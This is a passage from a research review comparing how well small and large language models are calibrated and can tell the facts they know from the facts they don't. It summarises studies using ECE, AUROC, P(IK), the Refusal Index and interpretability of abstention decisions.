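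In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found the same trend in four Anthropic base models, which had only been pretrained and ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Higher accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain this, because they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks.

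"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models could judge their own answers to open questions. It used P(True), the probability a model gives to its proposed answer being true. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was much better, and performance improved with model size in almost all cases.

However, some of the smaller models also looked well calibrated on arithmetic, programming and maths word problems. Kadavath and colleagues explain that these models got almost every question wrong, so they only had to give every answer a P(True) near zero to be well calibrated. This is a real case of version A from the thousand-question example, and it resembles OpenAI's Māori case. The 20 examples probably helped, since most of a weak model's examples would have shown wrong answers labelled as false.

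Models of every size could also tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a small model had written them, presumably because its mistakes were cruder. But larger models were better judges, and this more than made up for their own answers being harder to judge.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is closer to what OpenAI's post describes. It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to each model to estimate P(IK) and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know".

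On new trivia questions, the smallest models had a higher calibration error than the largest, which were very well calibrated. The skill carried over only partly to other tasks, though generally better in larger models. Even the 52B model, when trained on trivia alone, gave uniformly low P(IK) on Lambada, a missing-word test. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%.

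P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models with different training data. Each gave a P(IK) about six points higher to questions that only it got right than to questions that only the other got right. So a small part of P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA and used it to compare two pairs of OpenAI models, GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview with o1-mini. The paper gives no parameter counts, but the "mini" model is the smaller of each pair. The gap in knowledge was large: GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview answered 42.7%, compared with 8.1% for o1-mini.

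When Wei and colleagues asked four models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, all four overstated it, but the larger model of each pair was better calibrated. The researchers then asked each question 100 times and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. The larger models were again better calibrated, and for o1-preview the two figures roughly matched.

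The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. This probably made GPT-4o look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions, but it was still better calibrated than its smaller version.

### Accuracy rises to meet a fixed confidence

Shen provides the most detailed evidence on models that people can run on a laptop. The study covers eleven instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. A single prompt asked for both the letter of an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The study set aside 200 questions from each of ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA for fitting corrections, which left 1,271 and 617 for testing. The models made 25,168 predictions in all.

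In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%. A small model that tended to pick the first option would have looked accurate, and also well calibrated if it was confident. Shen therefore shuffled the options before testing.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
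|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
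| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

Within each family, ECE falls as size increases, with one small exception between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on ARC. This is not strong evidence that larger models are better at identifying which of their answers are likely to be wrong, because the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improves because accuracy rises towards a stated confidence that hardly changes, and that larger models don't express more uncertainty.

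The published figures allow a rough estimate of each model's average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit. Across the 22 pairs of model and test, the sum ranges from 0.79 to 0.98 and averages 0.90. Subtracting a model's accuracy from 0.90 predicts its ECE to within 0.05 on average, without using the model's size.

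Smaller models may be slightly less confident, but not by nearly enough to match their lower accuracy. On ARC, the sum is 0.83 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.94 for Qwen2.5-14B, a difference of 11 points, while their accuracy differs by 58 points.

So a small model can be as well calibrated as a larger one if its questions are easier. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 66.5% of the ARC questions right and had an ECE of 0.210. Qwen2.5-7B, nearly five times the size, got 69.2% right on TruthfulQA and had an ECE of 0.211. The larger models in Shen's study have a low ECE because they answer more questions correctly, so a large instruction-tuned model should become badly calibrated on questions hard enough to bring its accuracy down.

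The fixed confidence seems to persist across prompts. Shen reworded the request for three models, and their median confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 while their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, also notes that instruction-tuned models of 3B to 9B give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

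### What the fixed confidence does to corrections

Temperature scaling often fails on these models because it can't lower high confidence below 50%. Even a temperature of 100 only lowers 90% to 50.5%.

In eight of the 22 pairs, Shen's search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100. All eight involved models of 3B or smaller with accuracy below one half. The abstract states that ECE in all eight came within one percentage point of its theoretical floor, one half minus the accuracy, but the figures in the results show that only five did. The other three were within about three points.

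The problem is specific to rescaling a single stated number. Jiang and colleagues used temperature scaling on a test where UnifiedQA-3B was right only 43% of the time, and ECE fell from 0.144 to 0.075. They applied the temperature to the probabilities of all the options together. Raising the temperature makes these probabilities more even, so with four options, confidence can fall as low as 25%.

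Platt scaling isn't limited by this floor, but it left Gemma3-1B with confidence scores that barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The larger Gemma3-12B has the same weakness. It got 89.2% of the ARC questions right and had an ECE of 0.068 with no correction, but its AUROC was only 0.509. It looks well calibrated because its confidence is high and most of its answers are right.

Shen also worked out when a developer could safely let a model answer without human help. The model answers when its confidence is above some threshold and passes every other question to a person. The developer sets a risk budget, the highest acceptable share of wrong answers among those the model gives. Suppose that on the calibration questions the model gave $n$ answers above the threshold, of which $k$ were wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate $R$ at which so few mistakes would occur only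 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}R^{j}(1-R)^{n-j}=0.05$$

If $R$ is within the risk budget, the threshold is certified. A developer who tries many thresholds may find one that passes by luck, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried.

With a risk budget of 20%, only three of the 22 pairs earned a certificate:

| Model and test | Share of questions answered | Error rate on the answers given |
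|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC, the certificates mostly confirm that the two models are accurate, because the models answer nearly every question. Using confidence to decide which questions to answer makes much difference only on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 21.5% of all questions there, and declining to answer more than half of them lowered its error rate to 14.2%.

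No pair earned a certificate with a budget of 10%, partly because 200 calibration questions are too few to establish such a low error rate. Even with a single threshold, a model that answered all 200 could make at most 12 mistakes and still earn a certificate. Small samples may also explain why Gemma3-12B earned no certificate on ARC at 20%, although its error rate on the test questions was only 10.8%.

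Thresholds also transferred badly between tests. Shen chose thresholds for five models on ARC and reused them on TruthfulQA. Before any correction, all five models exceeded the 20% budget there, Llama3.1-8B by 29.6 points.

### Falling confidence in the Pythia models

In the Pythia models, ECE fell for the opposite reason. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight Pythia base models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same text in the same order, so the comparison isolates size unusually well. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, every model did only slightly better than chance, but ECE fell with each increase in size as the models' confidence became lower and less spread out.

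Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own capability, but the result could also occur without such awareness. A model that always gave each of the four options 25% would have an ECE near zero with no discrimination, like version A. The larger Pythia models moved in this direction. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE but not AUROC, so we can't tell whether the larger models also became better at recognizing which answers they had right.

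The Pythia result still fits poorly with OpenAI's argument. The smallest of the eight models had learned almost nothing that would help it on MMLU, and giving each option equal probability would have been equivalent to answering "I don't know". But it was the worst calibrated, so lacking relevant knowledge didn't make low confidence easy for it to express.

One possible explanation is that very small base models struggle with the format. The five solved examples in the prompt may lead them to favour a letter for reasons that have little to do with the subject of the question. When predicting ordinary text, the task they were trained for, all eight models had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. When Zhu and colleagues had them predict the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, a more factual task, accuracy and calibration both improved clearly with size.

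The trend on MMLU mostly held when Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests on four other model families, though Meta's original LLaMA models had some outliers. Calibration also improved as a single model, Pythia-1.4B, was trained on more text. Its MMLU accuracy barely rose, but its ECE kept falling until the end of training, when it increased.

### Does instruction tuning explain the difference?

Pythia models are base models and Shen's are instruction-tuned, which could explain why confidence changed in one study and not in the other. Good evidence shows that instruction tuning harms calibration. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on two sets of instructions, and its calibration generally worsened. It worsened most with a repetitive set of machine-written examples, and less when they trained only a few added parameters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026)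 compares base and tuned versions of six models and reports that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and ECE by 13.1%. Adding the chat format that users normally see raised ECE by a further 2.7%.

The best evidence that small base models can be well calibrated comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. Base models from 0.5B to 70B were reliably well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

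Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the theory of Błasiok and colleagues, in which training removes miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix. To make such an adjustment, the model needs an internal estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need an estimate of which answer is correct. When the model reasons at length, it can't easily estimate in advance which answer it will give, so the argument no longer applies.

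This supports OpenAI's point that calibration can require much less than accuracy, since even a 0.5B model can be well calibrated. But the result is for base models, and people who run a small model on a phone or laptop usually use an instruction-tuned version, which loses this calibration.

Besides tuning, the two studies differ in how they measured confidence. Zhu and colleagues read it from token probabilities, while Shen asked the model to state it as a number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared both measures on the same answers from five instruction-tuned models. Their hardest test was MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question.

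| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |

Stated confidence was much worse in every case. Each model's accuracy and stated ECE add up to between 0.85 and 0.98, within the range for Shen's models, even though the questions were much harder. On four easier tests, the gap between the two signals was usually near zero or negative, as one would expect if stated confidence stays high and accuracy rises closer to it.

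The ECE of the token probabilities shows no clear trend with size. Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest ECE of the five models, and the ECEs of the two 7B models differed by a factor of 2.5. Small differences in method can also change ECE more than size does. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that ECE changed by 0.149 on average depending on whether they used the raw probability of the chosen letter or its share of the probability of all valid letters. That is more than the difference between the 3B and 11B models in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

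Asking a model for a number may be an especially bad way to elicit its confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), an interpretability study, a model that should have been uncertain wrongly expressed certainty 80% of the time when it had to give a numerical rating, 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it used words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), also an interpretability study, traces high stated confidence to a small group of components that are insensitive to whether the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. The models were all instruction-tuned, and the paper suggests that this training may strengthen the tendency to be overconfident.

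The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is therefore part of the explanation, and so is the choice of signal. A cleaner test would measure both signals on the same questions, using base and tuned versions of every size in one family. Comparisons between different companies' models are less reliable. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, found Qwen2.5-7B worse calibrated than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but warns that differences in instruction tuning complicate the comparison.

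### Multiple choice and rare facts

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which Shen lists as a limitation. Random guessing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and partial knowledge can rule out some options. With no options to choose from, a guess at an obscure scientist's birthday will almost certainly be wrong, so high confidence produces much more calibration error. A small model with 90% confidence on every SimpleQA question and 9% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.81, higher than any in Shen's table.

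Calibration also depends on the subject of the questions. The science in ARC will have appeared many times in even a small model's training data. On TruthfulQA, a model may be confident because the wrong answer appeared often in its training data. With a rare fact, the right answer may have appeared once or never, and there may be no common wrong answer. The model's confidence might therefore be lower, particularly if it is measured by agreement among samples, because a model that guesses dates at random will rarely give the same one twice.

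Standard multiple-choice tests also give a model no way to decline. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. Even their 52B model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help.

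## Can small models tell the facts they know from the facts they don't?

Larger models have a lower ECE mainly because they get more answers right, so their lower ECE doesn't show that they are better at recognizing their mistakes. A better test is discrimination, which is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In most comparisons, small models discriminate less well than larger ones. However, extra size seems to help less above about 7B parameters, and the gap depends on how confidence is measured. Part of the gap also comes from multiple-choice tests, which count lucky guesses as knowledge.

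### AUROC from 1.5B to 120B

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 in a study of peer pressure. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary in which other models had chosen a different answer, and then answered again. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes must distinguish right first answers from wrong ones. Hu therefore measured how well signals such as stated confidence and token probabilities did this. Each model answered 200 questions per test.

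| Qwen2.5 model | AUROC of the best signal |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | close to 0.5 |
| 7B | 0.78 |
| 14B | 0.73–0.77 |
| 32B | 0.76–0.83 |
| 72B | 0.81 on ARC, 0.67 on TruthfulQA |

Models below a few billion parameters seem to be poor at telling the facts they know from the facts they don't. Above that size, the ability seems to stop improving with scale, and the evidence for this second finding is stronger. In another table, the 7B model scores 0.89 on ARC and 0.68 on TruthfulQA, slightly above the 72B model on one and clearly above it on the other.

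The floor is doubtful because, in another test in the same paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B has an AUROC of 0.72 on ARC and 0.73 on TruthfulQA. The 3B model scores 0.80 and 0.85. Each figure comes from only 120 questions, but all four are well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Model family matters at least as much as size in this range. On ARC, Mistral-7B scored 0.67, Gemma-2-9B 0.72, Llama-3.1-8B 0.75, OLMo-2-7B 0.79 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.89.

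Size makes a clearer difference to stated confidence. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used three sets of mostly difficult multiple-choice questions: BBH, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Besides asking for a percentage, they counted words in the reasoning that express doubt, such as "maybe", and phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check". Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

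$$\text{HVR}=\frac{\text{number of hedges}}{\text{number of checks}+1},$$

and a high ratio suggests doubt that the model never resolved. They also combined this ratio with stated confidence, and tested semantic entropy, which measures how far ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The table averages each signal's AUROC over the three tests.

| Model | Stated confidence | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Both combined | Semantic entropy |
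|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence improves by 0.19 from the smallest model to the largest, while the hedge-to-verify ratio hardly changes. So the 4B model's reasoning contains about as much information about its mistakes as the 120B model's does, but the 4B model is worse at turning that information into a percentage.

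These questions mostly test reasoning rather than memory, so the result may not hold for rare facts. The comparison also includes models from two families, and Qwen3-4B had usable results for only 225 of the 300 MMLU-Pro questions.

### How lucky guesses limit AUROC

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. No confidence signal can identify which guesses will be right, so a model that guesses often will have a low AUROC even if its confidence scores perfectly separate its guesses from its other answers.

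Suppose each question has four options. A model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest, so its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)/4$. Of its right answers, a share $K=(4a-1)/(3a)$ are ones it knew. If it is fully aware of which questions it knows, those answers always rank above its wrong ones, while its lucky guesses tie with them. The best AUROC it can reach is

$$K+\frac{1-K}{2}=\frac{7a-1}{6a}.$$

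Applying this formula to the accuracies that Shen measured on ARC gives very different limits for different sizes:

| Model | Accuracy on ARC | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.92 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.98 |

The formula is only a guide, since real models can often rule out one or two options. But it changes how we should interpret Shen's AUROCs for Gemma, 0.516 for the 1B model and 0.509 for the 12B model. The 1B model was guessing on almost every question, so it had almost no knowledge to recognize. The 12B model knew most of the answers, but its stated confidence still didn't separate them from its mistakes.

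An AUROC near 0.5 on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a very small model lacks self-knowledge. But guessing would not explain an AUROC that low for Qwen2.5-1.5B if the model got about two thirds of the questions right, as it did in Shen's study.

### Do refusals fall on the right questions?

Open questions largely avoid this problem, because a random guess at a name or date is almost never right. They also let researchers test whether the model declines questions it would get wrong, which is the decision that matters most to users. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Refusal Index.

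For question $i$, let $r_i$ be the probability that the model declines, and $w_i$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer if it has to answer. The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{RI}=\text{Corr}\big(\text{rank}(r_i),\,\text{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

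Estimating these probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues use two runs. The model may decline questions in the first run but must answer all the declined ones in the second. Each question then falls into one of four groups, based on whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong.

To get from these four counts to a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly the model tends to decline it and one for how difficult it is. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The model declines when the first score passes a threshold and is wrong when the second does. The observed refusal and error rates fix the thresholds, and the researchers choose the $\rho$ that best fits the four counts. The index is then

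$$\text{RI}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

Suppose a model declines 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 of the 1,000 wrong if it answered them all. If it declined at random, it would get about 250 of the declined questions wrong, and the index would be 0. If it would get 333 of them wrong, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the index is about 0.48. In the second case, the model is wrong on a third of the questions it answers and would have been right on a third of those it declined.

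The index stays fairly stable when models are prompted to be more or less cautious. Across four such prompts, it varied by an average of 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for SimpleQA's F-score. More cautious prompts mostly made models decline more questions, without making them much better at choosing which ones.

Here are the results on SimpleQA for five pairs of models from the same developer:

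| Smaller model | RI | Larger model | RI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | GPT-4.1 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.12 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.15 | GLM-4.5 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.34 | Qwen3-235B | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 |

Pan and colleagues found no strong correlation between the index and size, and concluded that model family predicts the index best. The pairs fit that conclusion, but they don't favour small models. The smaller model does much worse in two pairs and about equally well in the other three. The two Claude models come from different generations. Their score of 0.52 is the highest of the 16 models on SimpleQA, but only slightly better than that of the model in the example.

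The study provides little evidence about models that run on a laptop, because the smallest model with a stated size was Gemma-3-12B. Its index on SimpleQA was 0.25, which is outside the published 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, it scored 0.36, while four models of 32B to 123B scored between 0.48 and 0.54. This suggests that 12B may already be small enough to be a disadvantage, but Gemma is only one model. Much smaller models may be hard to test, since the method only works if a model reliably follows instructions to decline or to answer.

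### Why models answer when they should decline

A model may contain information indicating that it can't answer a question, yet answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten instruction-tuned models from 3B to 14B parameters, two sizes from each of five families. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Some of these asked about future events or unsolved problems (KUQ), some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer (SQuAD 2.0), and some needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed (MuSiQue).

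They look at the model just before it generates the first token of its response, when it has a score $z_t$ for every possible token $t$. They identified a set $\mathcal{A}$ of 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". All other tokens form the set $\mathcal{C}$ and count as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

$$\Delta=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}z_t.$$

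If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did.

A language model consists of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which transforms the result. These components all add their outputs to a running total, so the margin is (approximately) a sum of their contributions:

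$$\Delta=\kappa+\sum_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ collects a few remaining terms. A positive $v_k$ pushes towards answering and a negative one towards declining. Adding the contributions in order shows how the decision develops:

1. Over the first 80% of the layers, the total builds up in favour of answering, whether or not the model eventually declines.
2. On unanswerable questions that the model declines, the total then falls sharply.
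3. On unanswerable questions that it answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through. It then falls too, but not below zero.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model has information that the question is unanswerable, but it still hallucinates because the correction comes late and is too weak.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the components responsible. They attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate. They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together, these two types make up the "commit-abstain circuit", which contained between 2% and 12% of each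 model's components.

These labels can be misleading. A gate stays open if its component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that pushes towards declining only on unanswerable questions meets that condition, so it would be labelled commitment-promoting. This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of decisions switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The evidence for a late correction is stronger, because the running totals don't depend on the labels.

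The study is useful for comparing model sizes because every model was given the same questions with the same labels. False commitment is the share of unanswerable questions that a model leans towards answering, and false abstention is the share of answerable questions that it leans towards declining.

| Models | AUROC of the margin | False commitment | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.72 → 0.81 | 31.5% → 20.8% | 38.9% → 45.5% |
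| Qwen 3.5 4B → 9B | 0.76 → 0.82 | 34.4% → 10.7% | 26.9% → 45.4% |
| Phi-4 mini (4B) → 14B | 0.81 → 0.86 | 32.2% → 16.2% | 21.3% → 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B → 12B | 0.75 → 0.88 | 41.1% → 26.3% | 24.8% → 16.0% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 0.82 → 0.88 | 23.7% → 35.6% | 29.2% → 9.4% |

(In a separate experiment on the same models, the starting rates of false commitment are two to four points higher, with the same pattern.)

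False commitment is lower for the larger model in four of the five families. In three of those, Llama, Qwen and Phi, the larger model also wrongly declines more of the answerable questions, so part of the improvement comes from a general shift towards declining. The larger Ministral model shifts towards answering instead, and only Gemma improves on both measures. A uniform shift doesn't affect AUROC, which is higher for the larger model in all five families, by 0.08 on average.

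Much of the larger models' advantage seems to come from understanding the passage better. On SQuAD 2.0, the average AUROC rises from 0.73 for the smaller models to 0.84 for the larger ones. On KUQ, where there is no passage to read, it rises only from 0.76 to 0.81, and the larger Qwen and Phi models do slightly worse than the smaller ones.

### Familiar names and half-learned facts

Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to unanswerable questions. But a question about an obscure scientist's birthday has an answer, and nothing in its wording suggests otherwise. The model can only identify it as a question it can't answer by detecting that it lacks the date.

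A familiar name can make this harder. In the Anthropic model described earlier, recognizing a name suppressed the default response of "I don't know", even when the model had no answer. If other models work similarly, the name initially pushes the model towards answering, and the missing date has to trigger a correction strong enough to reverse that push. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this case, so this explanation is only a plausible extension of their account.

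Models know many facts only partly. If a model answers the same question ten times and gets it right four times, it has learned something about the answer, but not enough to produce it reliably. A researcher who asks only once will record the fact as known 40% of the time and as unknown otherwise.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, looked for this ambiguity in the activations of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They sorted trivia questions according to whether the model answered correctly, then trained a simple probe to predict the outcome from the model's activations. If $\mathbf{x}$ holds the activations at the last token of the question, the probe learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$. Each question's distance from the boundary between "known" and "unknown" is

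$$d=\frac{|\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}+b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

The two groups separated cleanly far from the boundary but overlapped heavily near it, in what An and colleagues call a "gray zone". They attribute the overlap partly to lucky guesses and to correct answers marked wrong because of their format.

Llama3-8B got a combined score of 77.1 out of 100 for answering known questions and declining unknown ones when it was trained to decline using only the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. It scored 75.7 when the training selection included borderline questions. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that labels near the boundary are unreliable. However, a linear probe is a simple tool, and a better one might easily separate some of the questions in the overlap.

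Half-learned facts also limit AUROC. Suppose a model has an even chance on a share $h$ of the questions, is certain to be right or wrong on the others, and always states its true chance of being right. The only right and wrong answers it fails to separate are the half-learned ones, which tie. With an overall accuracy of $a$, its AUROC is

$$1-\frac{h^2}{8a(1-a)}.$$

A model that is right half the time has an AUROC of 0.98 if 20% of the facts are half-learned, but only 0.68 if 80% are. A small model that is right 10% of the time has an AUROC of 0.94 even if all its right answers come from half-learned facts, because most of its wrong answers are about facts it has no chance of getting right.

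The AUROC is much lower if the partial knowledge is spread thinly across many questions. A model with a one-in-ten chance on every question is also right 10% of the time, but its AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. A small model's AUROC therefore depends on whether it knows a few facts fairly well or many facts very weakly.

An and colleagues tested only 8B models, so we can't tell from their work how this changes with size. Researchers could measure it by sampling many answers to each question, as Kadavath and colleagues did to train P(IK), and counting the questions that models of each size get right only some of the time. In at least one encouraging case, Xi and colleagues' probe separated Qwen3-14B's right answers from its wrong ones well, even though the model got most of the questions wrong.

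### Each model has its own unknown facts

AUROC is also hard to compare across model sizes because models given the same questions differ in which answers they know. A small model may know the capitals of large countries but not small ones, and have to tell those two groups apart. A large model may know all the capitals and instead have to separate the birthdays of famous people, which it knows, from those of obscure people, which it doesn't.

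These differences can outweigh the effect of model size. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC ranged from 0.58 on MATH, a set of difficult math problems, to 0.89 on ARC.

Kadavath and colleagues found that small models' answers are easier to judge, which should give small models an advantage in recognizing their own mistakes. If they still have a lower AUROC, the raw comparison understates how much worse they are at recognizing them.

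Errors in the tests also matter more for large models. Pandey and colleagues checked 54 answers that were marked wrong but had no hedging in their reasoning. Only eight were real mistakes. Thirty were due to wrong answer keys or grading problems, and 16 to ambiguous questions.

Faulty answer keys could help explain why AUROC stops rising. Qwen2.5-72B got about 95% of the ARC questions right, which leaves about ten marked wrong in a sample of 200. If four of those were really right and the model gave them the same confidence as its other right answers, its AUROC would be only 0.80, even if it gave every real mistake lower confidence than any right answer. Hu reports an AUROC of 0.81. Nobody has shown that 2% of those questions have faulty keys, but about ten wrong answers are too few to establish that discrimination has stopped improving.

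Nguyen and colleagues avoid the moving boundary by using questions that are unanswerable for every model. In each family, the larger model is still better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which suggests that the benefit of size is real. However, their method has its own bias on KUQ, because a small model may be unable to answer some of the answerable questions from memory. If it declines to answer them, the test counts this as false abstention and lowers its AUROC.

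### Small models' internal signals

Small models may contain more information about their limits than their answers show. The hedge-to-verify ratio suggests this, since it works about as well for Qwen3-4B as for gpt-oss-120b. Nguyen and colleagues also provide evidence from activations.

They trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable. The model itself adds these contributions into a single margin, which can hide useful differences between them. The table gives average AUROCs on the test questions for the five smaller and five larger models.

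| | Model's own margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models (3B–4B) | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Larger models (8B–14B) | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The classifier helps the smaller models more, reducing the gap between the two groups from 0.08 to 0.05. A smaller model with the classifier does slightly better on average than a larger one without it. So a good part of the small models' disadvantage seems to come from how they use the information they have. However, the classifier needed labelled examples, and it learned to recognize only unanswerable questions, not questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

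Internal signals don't always outperform a model's outputs. Hu trained a probe on activations to predict whether a first answer was right, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as the best signals from the models' outputs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, a combination of stated confidence and two signals from token probabilities scored 0.05 lower on average than the best single signal.

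A model can contain information about whether its answer is correct without being able to use it easily. Hu shifted the activations of several models in the direction associated with being correct. Moderate shifts affected harmful and beneficial answer changes about equally, so they didn't help a model correct its wrong answers while keeping its right ones.

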